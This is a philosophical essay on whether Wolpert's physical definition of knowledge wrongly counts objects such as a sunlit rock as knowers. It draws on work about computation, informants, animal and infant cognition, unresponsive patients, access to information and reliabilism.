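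Physical knowledge requires correct answers in many world-states, not just a match on a single run. The rock that answers questions meets this requirement because, by the ordinary laws of heating, different light would have led to a different temperature and so to a different answer. Putnam's rock does not meet it. The later dispute over counterfactuals therefore has little bearing on Wolpert. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton passes through on one run. Even if implementing a trace is enough for a computation, it is not enough for physical knowledge.

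Wolpert's definition is also more permissive than Putnam's argument about inputs and outputs. Putnam grouped a system's internal states however he liked, but Chalmers notes that Putnam conceded we cannot assign its inputs and outputs arbitrarily. Wolpert lets us assign questions, which are inputs, and answers, which are outputs, as we like.

John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), gives the best-known example of this kind. He says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, perhaps by requiring the right causal relations between states. But he sees a deeper problem, because physics alone does not make anything a symbol. Natural objects might be shaped like chairs, he says,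 but they function as chairs only for someone who uses them that way. Chalmers answers that although an observer can choose among several descriptions of a system, whether a given description fits is an objective matter.

Each of them is partly right about the rock. The atom and the temperature objectively agree in world-states 1 and 4 and disagree in the other two. But nothing in the rock makes their agreement mean "yes" or makes a decayed atom a question about sunlight.

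### Restricting what counts as a question or an answer

A defender of Wolpert could try to limit which functions may serve as X and Y. A suitable limit would exclude the rock but allow a thermometer, which people use to answer questions about the temperature.

We could require that someone outside the device be able to choose its question without changing the fact in question. This would rule out questions set by the decay of a uranium atom, because nobody can make one decay on demand. The requirement is stricter than any in Wolpert's paper. His theorem about Alice and Bob requires their setups to be independent, which means only that every combination of setups is possible, whether or not anyone controls them.

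The stricter condition excludes the atom but not the rock. An astronaut can draw a chalk mark on the rock's underside or wipe it off, and the mark can take the atom's place in the table. A thermometer with two settings also meets the condition. An ordinary thermometer has no setting, but we could slide a marker along its scale and treat the marker's position as the question. We could also count the person who reads the thermometer as part of the device, but then we could also count a person who touches the rock as part of the rock's system.

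We could require the question and the fact to cause the answer jointly. In the lander's light sensor, the operator's setting and the light both act on a circuit, which then sends Earth a signal that has effects of its own. The rock fails this requirement with either the chalk or the atom. The chalk mark and the heat never interact, and their agreement has no effects. Chalmers considers a similar condition for computation, which would require a system's parts to be causally relevant to its operation, but he leaves open how to formulate it.

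A thermostat with a switch for heating and cooling can be described as answering questions. On "heating", an electrical contact closes if the room is colder than the chosen temperature, and on "cooling", it closes if the room is warmer. If we treat the two switch positions as the questions "Is it too cold?" and "Is it too warm?", and a closed contact as "yes", the thermostat answers both correctly. An ordinary thermometer cannot be described this way, because its reading depends on the temperature and not on any question. But it would be strange to say that a thermostat knows the room is cold and a more accurate thermometer on the same wall does not.

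Some stones would pass too. One example would be a thin flake with two layers of different minerals, one of which expands more in the heat, that is flat at some temperature between hot and cold. With the more expansive layer underneath, the flake's edges bend up when it is hot and down when it is cold. Turning the flake over reverses this. If "edges up" means yes, and the question is "Is it hot?" when the more expansive layer is underneath and "Is it cold?" when that layer is on top, the flake answers correctly in all four cases. An astronaut can choose the question by turning the flake over, and the flake's position and temperature together cause the answer.

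The flake would bend only slightly, but many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that works the same way. A condition based only on causes cannot easily include the strip and exclude the flake. One obvious difference is that somebody made the strip to respond to temperature. This brings back the idea of function, which philosophers have used to explain belief.

Flint himself suggested measuring how complicated the readout has to be, using circuit complexity, which is the number of elementary logical operations needed to compute a function. He proposed that knowledge might accumulate in a system as the simplest readout that gives the right answers becomes simpler. This works well for his camera example. Estimating sleepiness from raw footage takes a very large number of operations, but if someone installed a program in the camera to make the estimates, the readout would only have to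 compare two stored numbers.

This condition does not exclude the rock. "Decayed and hot, or intact and cold" takes five operations: two *ands*, one *or* and two *nots*. Few useful readouts are simpler. Thermometers also meet the condition, so it separates the camera from the rock and the thermometer, but not those two from each other.

A related proposal explains why the rock qualifies as answering questions. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses the claim that a waterfall plays chess. A waterfall turns each of its possible initial states into a different final state, so with suitable labels we can interpret it as carrying out any rearrangement of a list, including one that turns chess positions into good moves. To play chess with the waterfall, someone would need one procedure for translating a chess position into a state of the water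 and another for translating the result back into a move. Aaronson conjectures that any such player could do equally well without the waterfall, using about the same time and memory. He therefore argues that claiming two computations are equivalent is empty unless one can translate between them by a method too weak to solve either problem by itself.

We can apply the same test to the rock by removing one feature at a time. Someone in a windowless cabin who has only a reading of the rock's temperature can use it to find out whether the Sun is shining on the rock. Without the reading they would have to guess, so the temperature helps them get the answer, unlike the waterfall. But they don't need the atom, because they can decide for themselves which question to ask. The rock therefore tracks the sunlight, but everything that makes this look like answering comes from the readout.

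We could require the readout to report the state of a single feature. The sensor would pass because its signal is one feature, and the rock would fail. But it is hard to say what counts as one feature. Since Y = A × T, T = A × Y. If somebody treated the atom and the "agreement" as basic, the temperature would be the combination. For a similar reason, Chalmers doubts that we can answer Putnam by calling his groupings unnatural. The best reason for preferring temperature is that it has effects the "agreement" does not have, such as warming the dust around the rock. So the limit on readouts also relies on causes.

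*Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) combines several of these ideas to explain why a rock in flight does not compute its own path. For a system to compute, its physical organisation must provide a way to put information in and read it out. Its states must also form groups that small disturbances do not upset, and its changes must match the steps of the abstract process. Without these, the claim that the rock computes is "an observer-side projection". The chalked rock fails because it has no physical mechanism for reading out the agreement. According to the paper, however, natural systems can compute if they have the right organisation, so a flake that bends is not ruled out merely because nobody made it.

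**Variables fixed in advance.** We could allow any features but insist on choosing them before we ask what the system knows. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, do this for imaginary observers made of classical particles. Each observer has a "manifest variable", a chosen feature of its physical state whose value is its record of the world, and it knows whatever its record entails. The choice of variable greatly affects what the observer learns. Suppose that an observer exchanges states with another object of the same size. If its record is its whole physical state, it learns everything about the object's previous state. If its record includes only the positions of its particles, it learns half as much, and if its record is always the same, it learns nothing.

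This prevents the observer's variables from changing with every new fact, so nobody could use the chalk mark for the light and another feature for the next question. But it does not exclude the rock. If we choose the rock's temperature as its manifest variable, the record of a hot rock at noon entails that the rock is in sunlight. The definition then works like the older one, with the manifest variable supplying the partition. A thermometer's reading meets the definition in the same way.

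Gonda and colleagues assume that the observer has background knowledge of how the interaction works and what the possible initial states were, and that this knowledge need not be part of the record. Requiring a rock to have that knowledge first would rule it out, but it would also rule out a thermometer and make the definition of knowledge circular. Gonda and colleagues leave open what would justify choosing one variable over another, and suggest that good records are stable and that others can copy them. The temperature of a large rock is stable for hours, and we can copy it with as many thermometers as we like.

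A designer could make the choice. Wolpert and Korbel (2025) observe in a later paper, *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, that the builders of a computer decide beforehand which physical states stand for which symbols. For a natural system, scientists must infer or impose that decision, and the same system often counts as performing infinitely many different computations, depending on how they do so. If only a designer's choice counted, a thermometer would meet the condition and a rock would not. But Wolpert and Korbel list the human brain among the systems that nobody designed. A thermometer could then know the temperature while a person could not, which is a worse result than the original problem.

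### Questions that someone has to understand

One could instead require that a knower understand the question. This excludes the rock, the flake, the thermostat and the thermometer. The operator on Earth understands what "sunlit?" means, while the light sensor only has a switch in one of two positions. The requirement also fits Wolpert's opening example, in which an agent considers a question and believes her answer. And it would explain why the uranium atom construction seems like a trick, since no one would think the atom's decay gives the rock anything to consider.

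Understanding a question seems to require some knowledge already. Someone who understands "Is the rock in sunlight?" must have some idea of what sunlight is and of what would make "yes" the right answer. This may not be the same as knowing facts, but it is at least the ability to think about something, and it is hard to see how a creature that knew nothing could have it. Wolpert wanted to describe knowledge using only variables of the physical universe. To include understanding among those variables, he would first have to say which physical states amount to understanding, and this is much of what a theory of knowledge was supposed to explain.

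Someone who tries to explain what makes a brain state a question can fall into what philosophers call the homunculus fallacy, after the Latin for "little man". Searle describes the problem in theories of vision, which often say that the brain turns the image on the retina into a description of the scene. He asks who reads the description. If something inside the brain reads it, the theory has explained one observer by assuming another. An office computer does not raise this problem, because the user reads the screen. But if a brain state is a question only because something inside the person understands it, we have to explain how that inner thing understands.

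The usual reply, which Searle takes from Daniel Dennett, is to divide the task among ever simpler helpers. A machine multiplies six by eight by adding six repeatedly, it adds by manipulating binary digits, and at the lowest level it only switches between two states, which takes no intelligence. Searle objects that even this level consists of zeros and ones only if someone interprets it that way. His objection works against anyone who thinks that simplicity alone turns a voltage into a symbol. It is weaker against theories of learned or evolved function. On these theories, a brain state can stand for something because of what it did for the creature or its ancestors, even if no one interprets it.

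Such a theory might explain how a brain state can be a question. It would exclude the flake, whose bending has no function, and would treat a thermostat's function as derived from its makers. But then function separates knowers from rocks, and the ability to answer is only a further condition. The theory would also bring back the problem of Swampman, who would answer every question about the weather correctly but would have no history to give his questions meaning.

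Wolpert's paper supports two readings of what it means to answer a question. In the mathematics, questions are only inputs, and a flake of stone can know that it is in sunlight. The remarks about the rock limit knowledge to sentient agents who answer questions, which suggests that these agents understand what they are asked. Wolpert needs the first reading to keep his definition purely physical and the second to exclude the rock.

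A middle way might be to judge understanding by the range of questions a system can handle. The light sensor handles two questions, whereas a person who understands "sunlit?" can also say whether the rock casts a shadow. Aaronson similarly suggests defining mathematical knowledge by the infinite families of questions someone can answer quickly, instead of by single answers. This explains how a person can know that 1,591 is 43 × 37 without being able to find the factors of such numbers, since they have a fast method for multiplying but none for factorising.

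He also raises the difficulty that one question can belong to both a hard family of questions and an easy one. People find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but every large number that ends in 0 is composite. The question whether 432,150 is composite belongs to both families, and we would expect someone to know the answer only if they noticed the final 0. So besides having a method, they must recognise that the question is of a kind the method can answer, and recognising this is already part of understanding the question. If we try to reduce this recognition to giving correct answers to still more questions, we have to decide whether a machine that looked up all the right answers in an enormous table would understand the questions.

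## Whether a knower must be able to answer

Every knower might be able to answer questions, even if nobody can say exactly what answering a question takes. Wolpert claims that sentient agents who know something can correctly answer arbitrary questions about what they know, "either implicitly or explicitly". He gives no argument for this claim, and animals, infants and some patients with brain injuries seem to know things that they cannot tell anybody.

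### Informants and sources of information

Alan White, in *The Nature of Knowledge* (1982), held that knowing is the ability to give the correct answer to a possible question. Nobody has to ask the question, so a person can know for years where the spare key is without being asked. White's formula is more demanding than Wolpert's definition in one respect. Someone who knows who, where or when must be able to supply the answer, whereas an inference device only has to output yes or no to a proposed answer.

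One might object that White has the order of explanation backwards, since we often say that a person could answer because she knew. Elizabeth Fricker's paper on a related view, *Know first, tell later*, has this order in its title. But we also say that a man could lift a suitcase because he is strong, even though strength is itself an ability to lift things. That explanation is still informative because it attributes one performance to a more general ability. White could say that knowledge explains an answer in the same way.

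Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), asked what people need the concept of knowledge for. He imagined a small community whose members depend on one another for information. Someone who wants to find out whether a tiger is near the village needs to pick out a person who can tell her, and Craig held that our concept of a knower grew out of the concept of a good informant. Kusch and McKenna, in *The genealogical method in epistemology* (2018), write that the inquirer looks for an informant who is honest, within reach, understandable, and as likely to be right as her needs require. The informant should also be able to convince her and show some sign of being well placed to know, such as sitting at the top of a tree.

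Craig contrasted informants with mere sources of information, such as the rings in a tree stump. Anyone can learn the tree's age by counting the rings, but the stump does not respond to anyone's wish to know. The rock on the Moon is also a mere source. An astronaut could measure its temperature and work out that the Sun has been shining on it, but the rock cannot be honest or try to help. MacBain (2004) explains in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* that, for Craig, an informant also understands why the inquirer wants the information.

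People can be mere sources too. Miranda Fricker, in *Group Testimony?*, imagines a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose. He is only a source if you infer from his nose that it was sunny, and an informant if he tells you so. He knows about the weather either way, so we can use something as a mere source even if it has knowledge. The friend differs from the rock because he could have told you.

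Craig and Wolpert exclude the rock for different reasons, and they disagree about the lander's light sensor. The sensor meets Wolpert's definition, but by Craig's standard it is only a source of information, like the clocks and barometers that Miranda Fricker mentions. Fricker borrows an example from the philosopher Annette Baier, in which Immanuel Kant's neighbours tell the time by his regular habits. If he sleeps in one morning, they may be annoyed, but he has not let them down. But if a neighbour asks him the time and he carelessly gives the wrong answer, she can fairly resent it. It would make no sense to resent a light sensor this way, however many questions it had answered.

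Craig's account doesn't imply that every knower can or will answer, because some people know things and never tell anyone. MacBain defends Craig by replying that a secretive person's channels of communication should be open, even though they are not. This reply is weak because a doctor should not reveal a patient's secret but still knows it.

A better defence is that Craig was explaining why people have the concept of knowledge, not stating conditions that every knower must meet. Once people recommend informants to one another and act in groups, they care less about whether a particular inquirer can get the answer from a particular person. According to Kusch and McKenna, only the early concept is closely tied to telling, and even there Craig did not treat the six features as strict requirements. His account therefore allows for knowers who cannot answer.

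### Animals and infants

In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, Hilary Kornblith (2002) argued that philosophers should study knowledge itself, as scientists study other natural phenomena, rather than our concept of it. Biologists already explain animals' behavior by what the animals know. The piping plover, a small shorebird, leads predators away from its nest by dragging a wing as if it were broken. To do this well, it has to keep track of both the nest and the predator. Kornblith took knowledge to be true belief produced by the kind of reliable capacity that natural selection has preserved because it helps animals meet their needs. He rejected the view that a knower must take part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons.

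In a doctoral thesis comparing the two philosophers, Hanson (2010) notes that Kornblith stresses the continuity between animal and human knowledge, while Craig focuses on a distinctly human practice of sharing information. She recommends learning from both. If they describe different aspects of knowledge, answering may be central to the role knowledge plays among people without being part of what it is to know.

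Experiments with chimpanzees give more detailed evidence. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001), Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello made a subordinate chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for food. The two waited on opposite sides of an area with two barriers. An experimenter hid food on the subordinate's side of one barrier. The subordinate always watched, and could also see whether the dominant was watching. In some trials the dominant saw everything. In others it saw nothing, or saw the food go behind one barrier but missed a later move to the other. The experimenters then let both animals into the area.

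The subordinates approached the food and got it more often when the dominant had not seen where it was. In a second experiment, the experimenters sometimes replaced the dominant that had watched with another that had not, and the subordinates adjusted to this. In a third, the dominant had seen the experimenter hide only one of two pieces of food, and the subordinates did not choose consistently between them. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the changed nature of the competition, but it could also mean that the animals understood less than the other experiments suggest.

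It is hard to deny that the subordinate animal in such experiments knew where the food was, although it could not have told anyone. Whether it also knew what the dominant animal knew is more open to dispute, and some critics think that a subordinate may simply avoid food that a rival has looked at, without any idea of what the rival knows.

Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge before Belief*, use evidence of this kind to argue that recognising what others know is more basic than recognising what they believe, and that other primates recognise knowledge but not belief. Antilici reports in *Knowledge First* that the philosopher Timothy Williamson remarked that children also appear to acquire the concept of knowledge before that of belief, which would be surprising if the concept of knowledge included that of belief.

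Phillips and colleagues suggest that the main function of recognising knowledge is to learn from others, which is close to Craig's view. Learning from others cannot explain what the subordinate chimpanzees did. They had already seen where the food was, so they did not need an informant. They kept track of what the dominant chimpanzee had seen so that they could reach the food first. If they had a concept of a knower, they used it to identify a dangerous competitor.

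Infants show what they expect before they can speak. In an experiment by Yuyan Luo and Susan Johnson (2009), six-month-olds watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two objects. If she had been able to see both, the infants looked longer when she later reached for the other one, as though they had expected her to keep to her choice. They did not look longer if a screen had hidden the other object from her but not from them. The infants seem to have registered what she could see, but they were not trying to tell anyone, and their looks became an answer only when psychologists compared how long they lasted.

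### Patients who seem unresponsive

After a severe brain injury, some people are awake at times but show no sign of awareness, a condition called a vegetative state. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman with this diagnosis, five months after a traffic accident. They scanned her brain with fMRI, which measures changes in blood flow, while asking her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. The tennis instruction produced activity in a region that helps to plan movement, and the house instruction produced activity in regions used for navigation. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

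Critics doubted that the woman was aware. The neurologist Lionel Naccache, quoted in The Psychologist, asked why a conscious patient would make no deliberate movements when the injury had spared her motor pathways. Others suggested that a word such as "tennis" might trigger the brain activity automatically. Owen and colleagues replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that automatic reactions to words are brief, whereas her activity lasted the full 30 seconds until they told her to rest. This is good evidence that she understood and followed the instructions, but it doesn't show that she could answer questions, because nobody had asked her any.

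In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti and colleagues scanned 54 patients, 23 diagnosed as being in a vegetative state and 31 with slight or intermittent signs of awareness. Five could produce the two patterns on request, including four from the vegetative group. The team then asked one of the five, a man who had been in a traffic accident about five years earlier, six yes-or-no questions about his life. He was told to imagine playing tennis for one answer and moving through a familiar place for the other. The scans showed clear, correct answers to five questions, but almost no activity in the relevant regions for the sixth. Someone guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts.

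Two of these questions fit Wolpert's definition well. It requires a yes for the actual value and a no for the others. When the team asked the man whether his father's name was Alexander, he correctly answered yes, and when they asked whether it was Thomas, he correctly answered no. The sixth question fits less well, because an inference device must always give an answer.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of such patients, combined results from 353 adults at six centres. Staff examined each patient at the bedside, then gave commands such as "imagine playing tennis" or "open and close your hand" while recording brain activity with fMRI, electrodes on the scalp (EEG), or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded in their brain activity. About half of these had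 already shown some other sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes.

The other 112 patients visibly responded to commands, but the scans detected a response in only 43 of them (38%). *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following in Traumatic Disorders* reports the same problem on a small scale. Three patients who followed commands at the bedside all failed to do so on the tennis task, as did one of ten healthy volunteers. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tasks demand more memory and concentration than a simple command, since a patient has to keep going for minutes. They also set their statistical thresholds to avoid false positives, which meant missing some real responses.

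A quarter may therefore be an underestimate for the patients in this study. It may not apply to patients elsewhere, because the share ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, and the long-term patients had survived and could reach a specialised hospital. The 60 positive results do not show what else those patients knew, but they do show that we cannot infer that a person knows nothing from their silence, or even from a scan that detects no response.

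### Abilities that a person cannot exercise

The man in Monti's study had presumably known his father's name throughout the years when he could not tell anyone. Someone who thinks that knowers must be able to answer can accept this. A pianist on an island without a piano still has the ability to play and lacks only an instrument. In the same way, the man already had the ability to answer questions about his father, and the scanner gave him the opportunity to use it.

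This reply needs a limit, or the rock will also count as having an unexercised ability. If we attached a thermometer, a switch and a radio to the rock, the assembly could answer questions about sunlight as well as the lander's sensor does. The scanner was also added equipment, but it contributed much less to the answers. Monti's team could use the same rule for every question, with one kind of mental imagery for yes and another for no. The rule contained nothing about the man's family, so the man must have matched each question with its answer. In the assembly on the Moon, the switch and the wiring do the matching, and the rock supplies only its temperature.

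General anaesthesia is a harder case. An anaesthetised woman cannot understand a question, let alone answer it silently, yet we would ordinarily say she still knows her father's name. The defender can say she retains the ability to answer, because she will be able to use it when the drug wears off, without learning anything new. But suppose an injury has permanently destroyed her ability to understand any question and left her memories intact. Ordinary usage does not settle whether she still knows her father's name. If she does, a knower need not be able to answer. If she does not, then memories she can never use are not knowledge, and her brain holds the name much as a book does.

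### What counts as an implicit answer

Wolpert does not explain what answering "implicitly" means. When he describes an agent who makes an observation, he treats her answer as a function of the state of her brain, so she need not say it aloud. On this reading, a paralyzed patient who hears a question and silently thinks of the right answer has answered it, even if no one has a brain scanner to detect the answer. The requirement still excludes the rock, and it needs no exception for paralysis.

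Allowing silent answers helps less with the chimpanzee, because nobody asked it a question it understood. We could instead count running to the left barrier as an implicit answer that the food is on the left, but this doesn't meet Wolpert's definition, because the chimpanzee would run left whether the question we had in mind was "Is it on the left?" or "Is it on the right?" The rock failed in the same way when we described it only as hot or cold.

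A trainer could teach the chimpanzee to press one button if a picture showed the right barrier and another if it did not. The animal would then respond to the question as well as to the food. But it would be odd to say that it knew where the food was only after this training, since it could find the food all along.

If an implicit answer is any behaviour or state that depends on the fact, the chimpanzee meets the requirement without training, but so does the rock, because its heat depends on the light. If an implicit answer is anything from which an observer could work out the answer, the requirement adds nothing to ascribed knowledge. Requiring an implicit answer therefore excludes the rock only if the answer has to be a thought, or if the behaviour has to do something for the system that heat does not do for the rock, as when the chimpanzee ran to the left to get food.

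### A neighbour in apartment 23-H

Human adults can usually answer questions about what they know, but not always. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans that he knows, but he cannot produce the name.

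The fact that would answer both questions is the same. In terms of world-states, it is a single event, E. The knowledge operator says either that Jack knows E or that he doesn't. If he does, it cannot explain why he fails to name the person in 23-H, and if he doesn't, it cannot explain how he knows where to deliver a letter addressed to her. Elga and Rayo therefore describe what information Jack can use in each situation, in what they call an access table:

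| What Jack has to do | Information available to him |
|---|---|
| Give the apartment, when he hears the name | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Give the name, when he hears the apartment | Nothing relevant |

Something about Jack before the question must explain why he answers so easily, even if he only acquires a belief about 23-H when somebody mentions Beatrice. If that something is a memory, we still have to say which questions bring it back, and the table contains that information.

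Wolpert claims that a knower can answer arbitrary questions about what they know. Jack is a counterexample, at least if the answers have to be explicit, because he can answer "Where does Beatrice live?" but not "Who lives in 23-H?" The problem does not show up under Wolpert's own definition, because the questions it uses already contain the name. Suppose that Jack says yes if a name makes him think of 23-H and no if it does not, and that this always gives the right answer. By Wolpert's definition, he then physically knows who lives in 23-H, although he cannot say who it is. White's formula fits ordinary speech better here. It implies that Jack knows where Beatrice lives but, for the moment, does not know who lives in 23-H.

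### Stalnaker on access to information

Elga and Rayo build on the work of Robert Stalnaker, who wanted to keep the possible-worlds account of belief without treating people as logically omniscient. In *Inquiry* (1984), he allowed that one person can have several belief states at once, each of which guides some of what the person does. Someone might believe P in one state and "if P then Q" in another, and never combine them. Neither state alone implies Q, so the person need not believe Q.

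In two later papers, both called *The Problem of Logical Omniscience* (1991 and 1999), Stalnaker argued that the problem is largely about access, since the same information can be available for one use and not for another. He also doubted that counting only the sentences a mind has stored would solve the problem. A person may be unable to retrieve a stored sentence when it matters, and may immediately produce an answer that was never stored. On this last point, Elga and Rayo cite Rohit Parikh's comparison to a customer who wants a book quickly and does not care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it on demand.

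Elga and Rayo illustrate the importance of access by asking whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people have to search before they think of "dreamt", although they have long known the word and how to spell it. Elga and Rayo hold that solving the puzzle makes old information available for a new task. Others think the solver learns something new, although any new information must have come from what was already in the solver's head, since the solver has not looked anything up.

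Elga and Rayo (2021) build a theory of decision from the tables in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. In this theory, a person has a separate set of probabilities for each kind of choice and uses the set for the choice at hand. Obvious logical information becomes available in batches as the person's attention shifts, so the theory can describe someone who reasons sensibly without seeing every consequence at once.

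An access table that gave every possible question its own row would only list what a person does, without explaining any of it. Elga and Rayo reply that a good table balances detail against system, but this leaves a theorist a lot of freedom. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate has a problem "of access, not ignorance". He finds the idea of separate fragments promising but too crude. All the relevant pieces are in plain view, and the player's difficulty is working out what follows from them.

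### From answers to tasks

People can use some information only to guide movement. Elga and Rayo discuss D.F., a patient whose brain damage left her very poor at describing the angle of a slot or matching it by turning a card in her hand. But when someone asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached out. Healthy people can also act on information that they fail to report. To turn right on a bicycle, a rider usually begins by steering slightly left. Competent cyclists do this on every ride, but most say the opposite when they explain how to turn.

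We could accommodate these cases by widening the answering requirement, so that a knower must be able to use the information for some task, such as answering a question. The chimpanzee can use the location of the food to fetch it, and the plover can use the location of its nest to lead predators away. An unresponsive patient may be able to use a name only to think about the person who bears it. The wider requirement also covers more than algorithmic knowledge, which depends on what an agent's algorithm returns when given a sentence.

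Availability could only be a necessary condition for knowledge, because false information can be available too. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups and just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. The witness can use both descriptions, but at least one must be wrong. Also, not everyone might agree that D.F. knows the angle of the slot. One could say that her hand responds to the angle but that she does not know it.

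The wider requirement also has to specify whose task it is. Elga and Rayo introduce the idea of access with two telephone books that contain the same listings, one sorted by name and the other by number. A computer hacker who has a number and wants to find out whose it is can do so quickly only with the second book. The information in that book is available for his task, but neither book knows anything. The rock's temperature is available in the same way to an astronaut who wants to know where the Sun has been shining.

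Elga and Rayo can use an access table to predict what someone will do only if they also know what that person wants, so their account applies to agents with goals. The rock has no goals and therefore no tasks of its own. This is a good reason not to count the rock as a knower, and it would apply equally if the rock's heat depended on a question as well as on the light. But the reason relies on goals, which are not part of Wolpert's definition.

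## Whether correct answers are enough

A chimpanzee may know where its food is without being able to answer a question about it. Something might also answer correctly without knowing. The lander's light sensor always registers the light correctly, and so does a suitable flake of stone, yet few people would say that either knows anything. Some philosophers explain this by requiring a knower to have reasons for its answers, or at least to grasp what follows from them. Others think reliability is enough, provided the knower has a belief.

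### Rust, a parrot and the space of reasons

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that when we call a state knowledge, we go beyond describing it and place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Suppose a woman looks at a tie and says "This is green." On Sellars's view, her report expresses knowledge only if it is a reliable sign that something green is in front of her and she knows that it is. A colour meter with a loudspeaker could be just as reliable, but its report would not express knowledge, because the meter would not know that the report was reliable.

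Sellars tells a story about John, who sells ties. When John's shop gets electric lighting, he calls a blue tie green, and a customer takes him outside to show him his mistake. John learns that the lighting matters, so when he is indoors he now says only that a tie looks green. For Sellars, being able to tell that a tie is green includes knowing which conditions are right for judging its color.

This seems to lead to a regress. John could only learn that his reports are reliable from many earlier observations, but on this account those observations were not knowledge, since he did not yet know that he was reliable. Sellars replied that John can now remember the earlier occasions and recognise that he was right, even if he did not count as knowing at the time. This avoids the regress, but it implies that small children who point at things and name their colours correctly do not know what colour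 those things are.

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and *Articulating Reasons* (2000), compares a person with a piece of iron and a parrot. Iron rusts where it is wet and not where it is dry, so in a sense it sorts its surroundings into wet and dry. A trainer could teach a parrot to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot might be as reliable as a person, but nothing follows from "red" for the parrot. A person who calls a card red is committed to its being coloured, and cannot also call it green all over. Brandom holds that to grasp a concept is to master such connections, and that without them a response is not a claim and so cannot be knowledge.

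This parrot fails Wolpert's definition for the same reason as a rock described only as hot or cold, because it squawks "red" whatever question we have in mind. But suppose every card is either red or green, and the trainer teaches the parrot to answer both "Is it red?" and "Is it green?" correctly. The parrot then physically knows the colour of the card, even if it has no idea that red things are coloured. Under the knowledge operator, a knower knows every consequence of what it knows, while under Wolpert's definition it need know hardly any, as his thermometer showed. Brandom wants something in between but doesn't say exactly how much, and it is hard to say how many consequences a two-year-old must grasp before saying "red" counts as a claim.

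Real parrots can also do more than Brandom's. Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot called Alex to name colours, shapes and materials. When shown two objects, he could say which of these they had in common. This is a small part of what people do with colour words, but it is more than a single trained response.

### The reliabilist reply

Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a reliable source, whether or not the believer can defend it. Armstrong's comparison with a good thermometer expresses this view. Alvin Goldman, who gave the theory its best-known form in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), distinguished having a justified belief from being able to justify it to someone else. Most adults know that Paris is the capital of France but have forgotten how they learned it. If knowing this required them to produce their evidence, they would have stopped knowing it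 when they forgot.

Reliabilists can exclude the iron because it has no beliefs. They can also explain the parrot without mentioning reasons. The parrot may well have a belief about the colour, for example if it has learned that red fruit is ripe. But its squawk does not have to express that belief, because a trainer could have taught it to squawk "seven" instead.

Brandom accepts part of this reply. He imagines an expert who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery by looking but cannot say how. She does not trust her first impressions and always waits for a microscope test. Colleagues who have seen how often her impressions are right could reasonably say that she knew before the test. But Brandom adds that she already understands what it would mean for a piece to be Toltec. Her record also gives her colleagues a reason to believe her, so reasons are still involved, though they need not be hers.

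Brandom's condition has more trouble with animals. He ties concepts to a social practice of making claims and asking for reasons, and chimpanzees do not take part in it. He grants that animals perceive and respond intelligently, but reserves conceptual understanding for creatures that can give reasons. Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge and reflective knowledge is one way to put the same point. But then Brandom's condition applies only to reflective knowledge, and something else must explain why the chimpanzee has animal knowledge and the iron has none.

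A grasp of consequences may not require language. In *Inferences About the Location of Food in the Great Apes* (2004), Josep Call showed apes two closed cups, only one of which contained food. When he shook the empty cup and it made no sound, some of the apes chose the other cup, apparently taking the silence as a sign that the food was elsewhere. Any single test of this kind could have a simpler explanation, but if an animal combines information in many such ways, it meets a version of Brandom's condition that does not mention speech. Iron and the flake of stone do not combine information in this way.

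### Truetemp

Keith Lehrer, in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), described a man who has beliefs, understands them and is always right, but seems to lack knowledge. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. He has no idea why he thinks about the temperature so often, and he never checks a thermometer. One day he thinks it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and it is. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp has correct information but does not know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea whether the information is correct.

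Truetemp satisfies every version of the answering requirement. He can say yes to "Is it 104 degrees?" and no to any other figure. He also understands the questions, so he can add that it is above freezing and too hot for a long run. If Lehrer is right, correct answers are not enough for knowledge, even when the person who gives them believes them and understands what they imply.

Some reliabilists reply that Truetemp does know, and that we hesitate only because the story is strange. Others add a condition. For example, ignoring a good reason to distrust a belief might prevent someone from knowing, and Truetemp has such a reason because precise figures come to his mind from nowhere. This seems right about his first day with the implant. If he later checked his thoughts against a thermometer for a month and they always agreed, it would be hard to deny that he knew the temperature, although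 the implant would be working as before.

People's judgements about the story are not very stable. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg found in *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2008) that people were more willing to credit Truetemp with knowledge if they had just read about someone who clearly did not know, and less willing if they had just read about someone who clearly did. So the story is weak evidence by itself, but it suggests that a knower may need some reason to trust the answer, which neither reliability nor understanding supplies.

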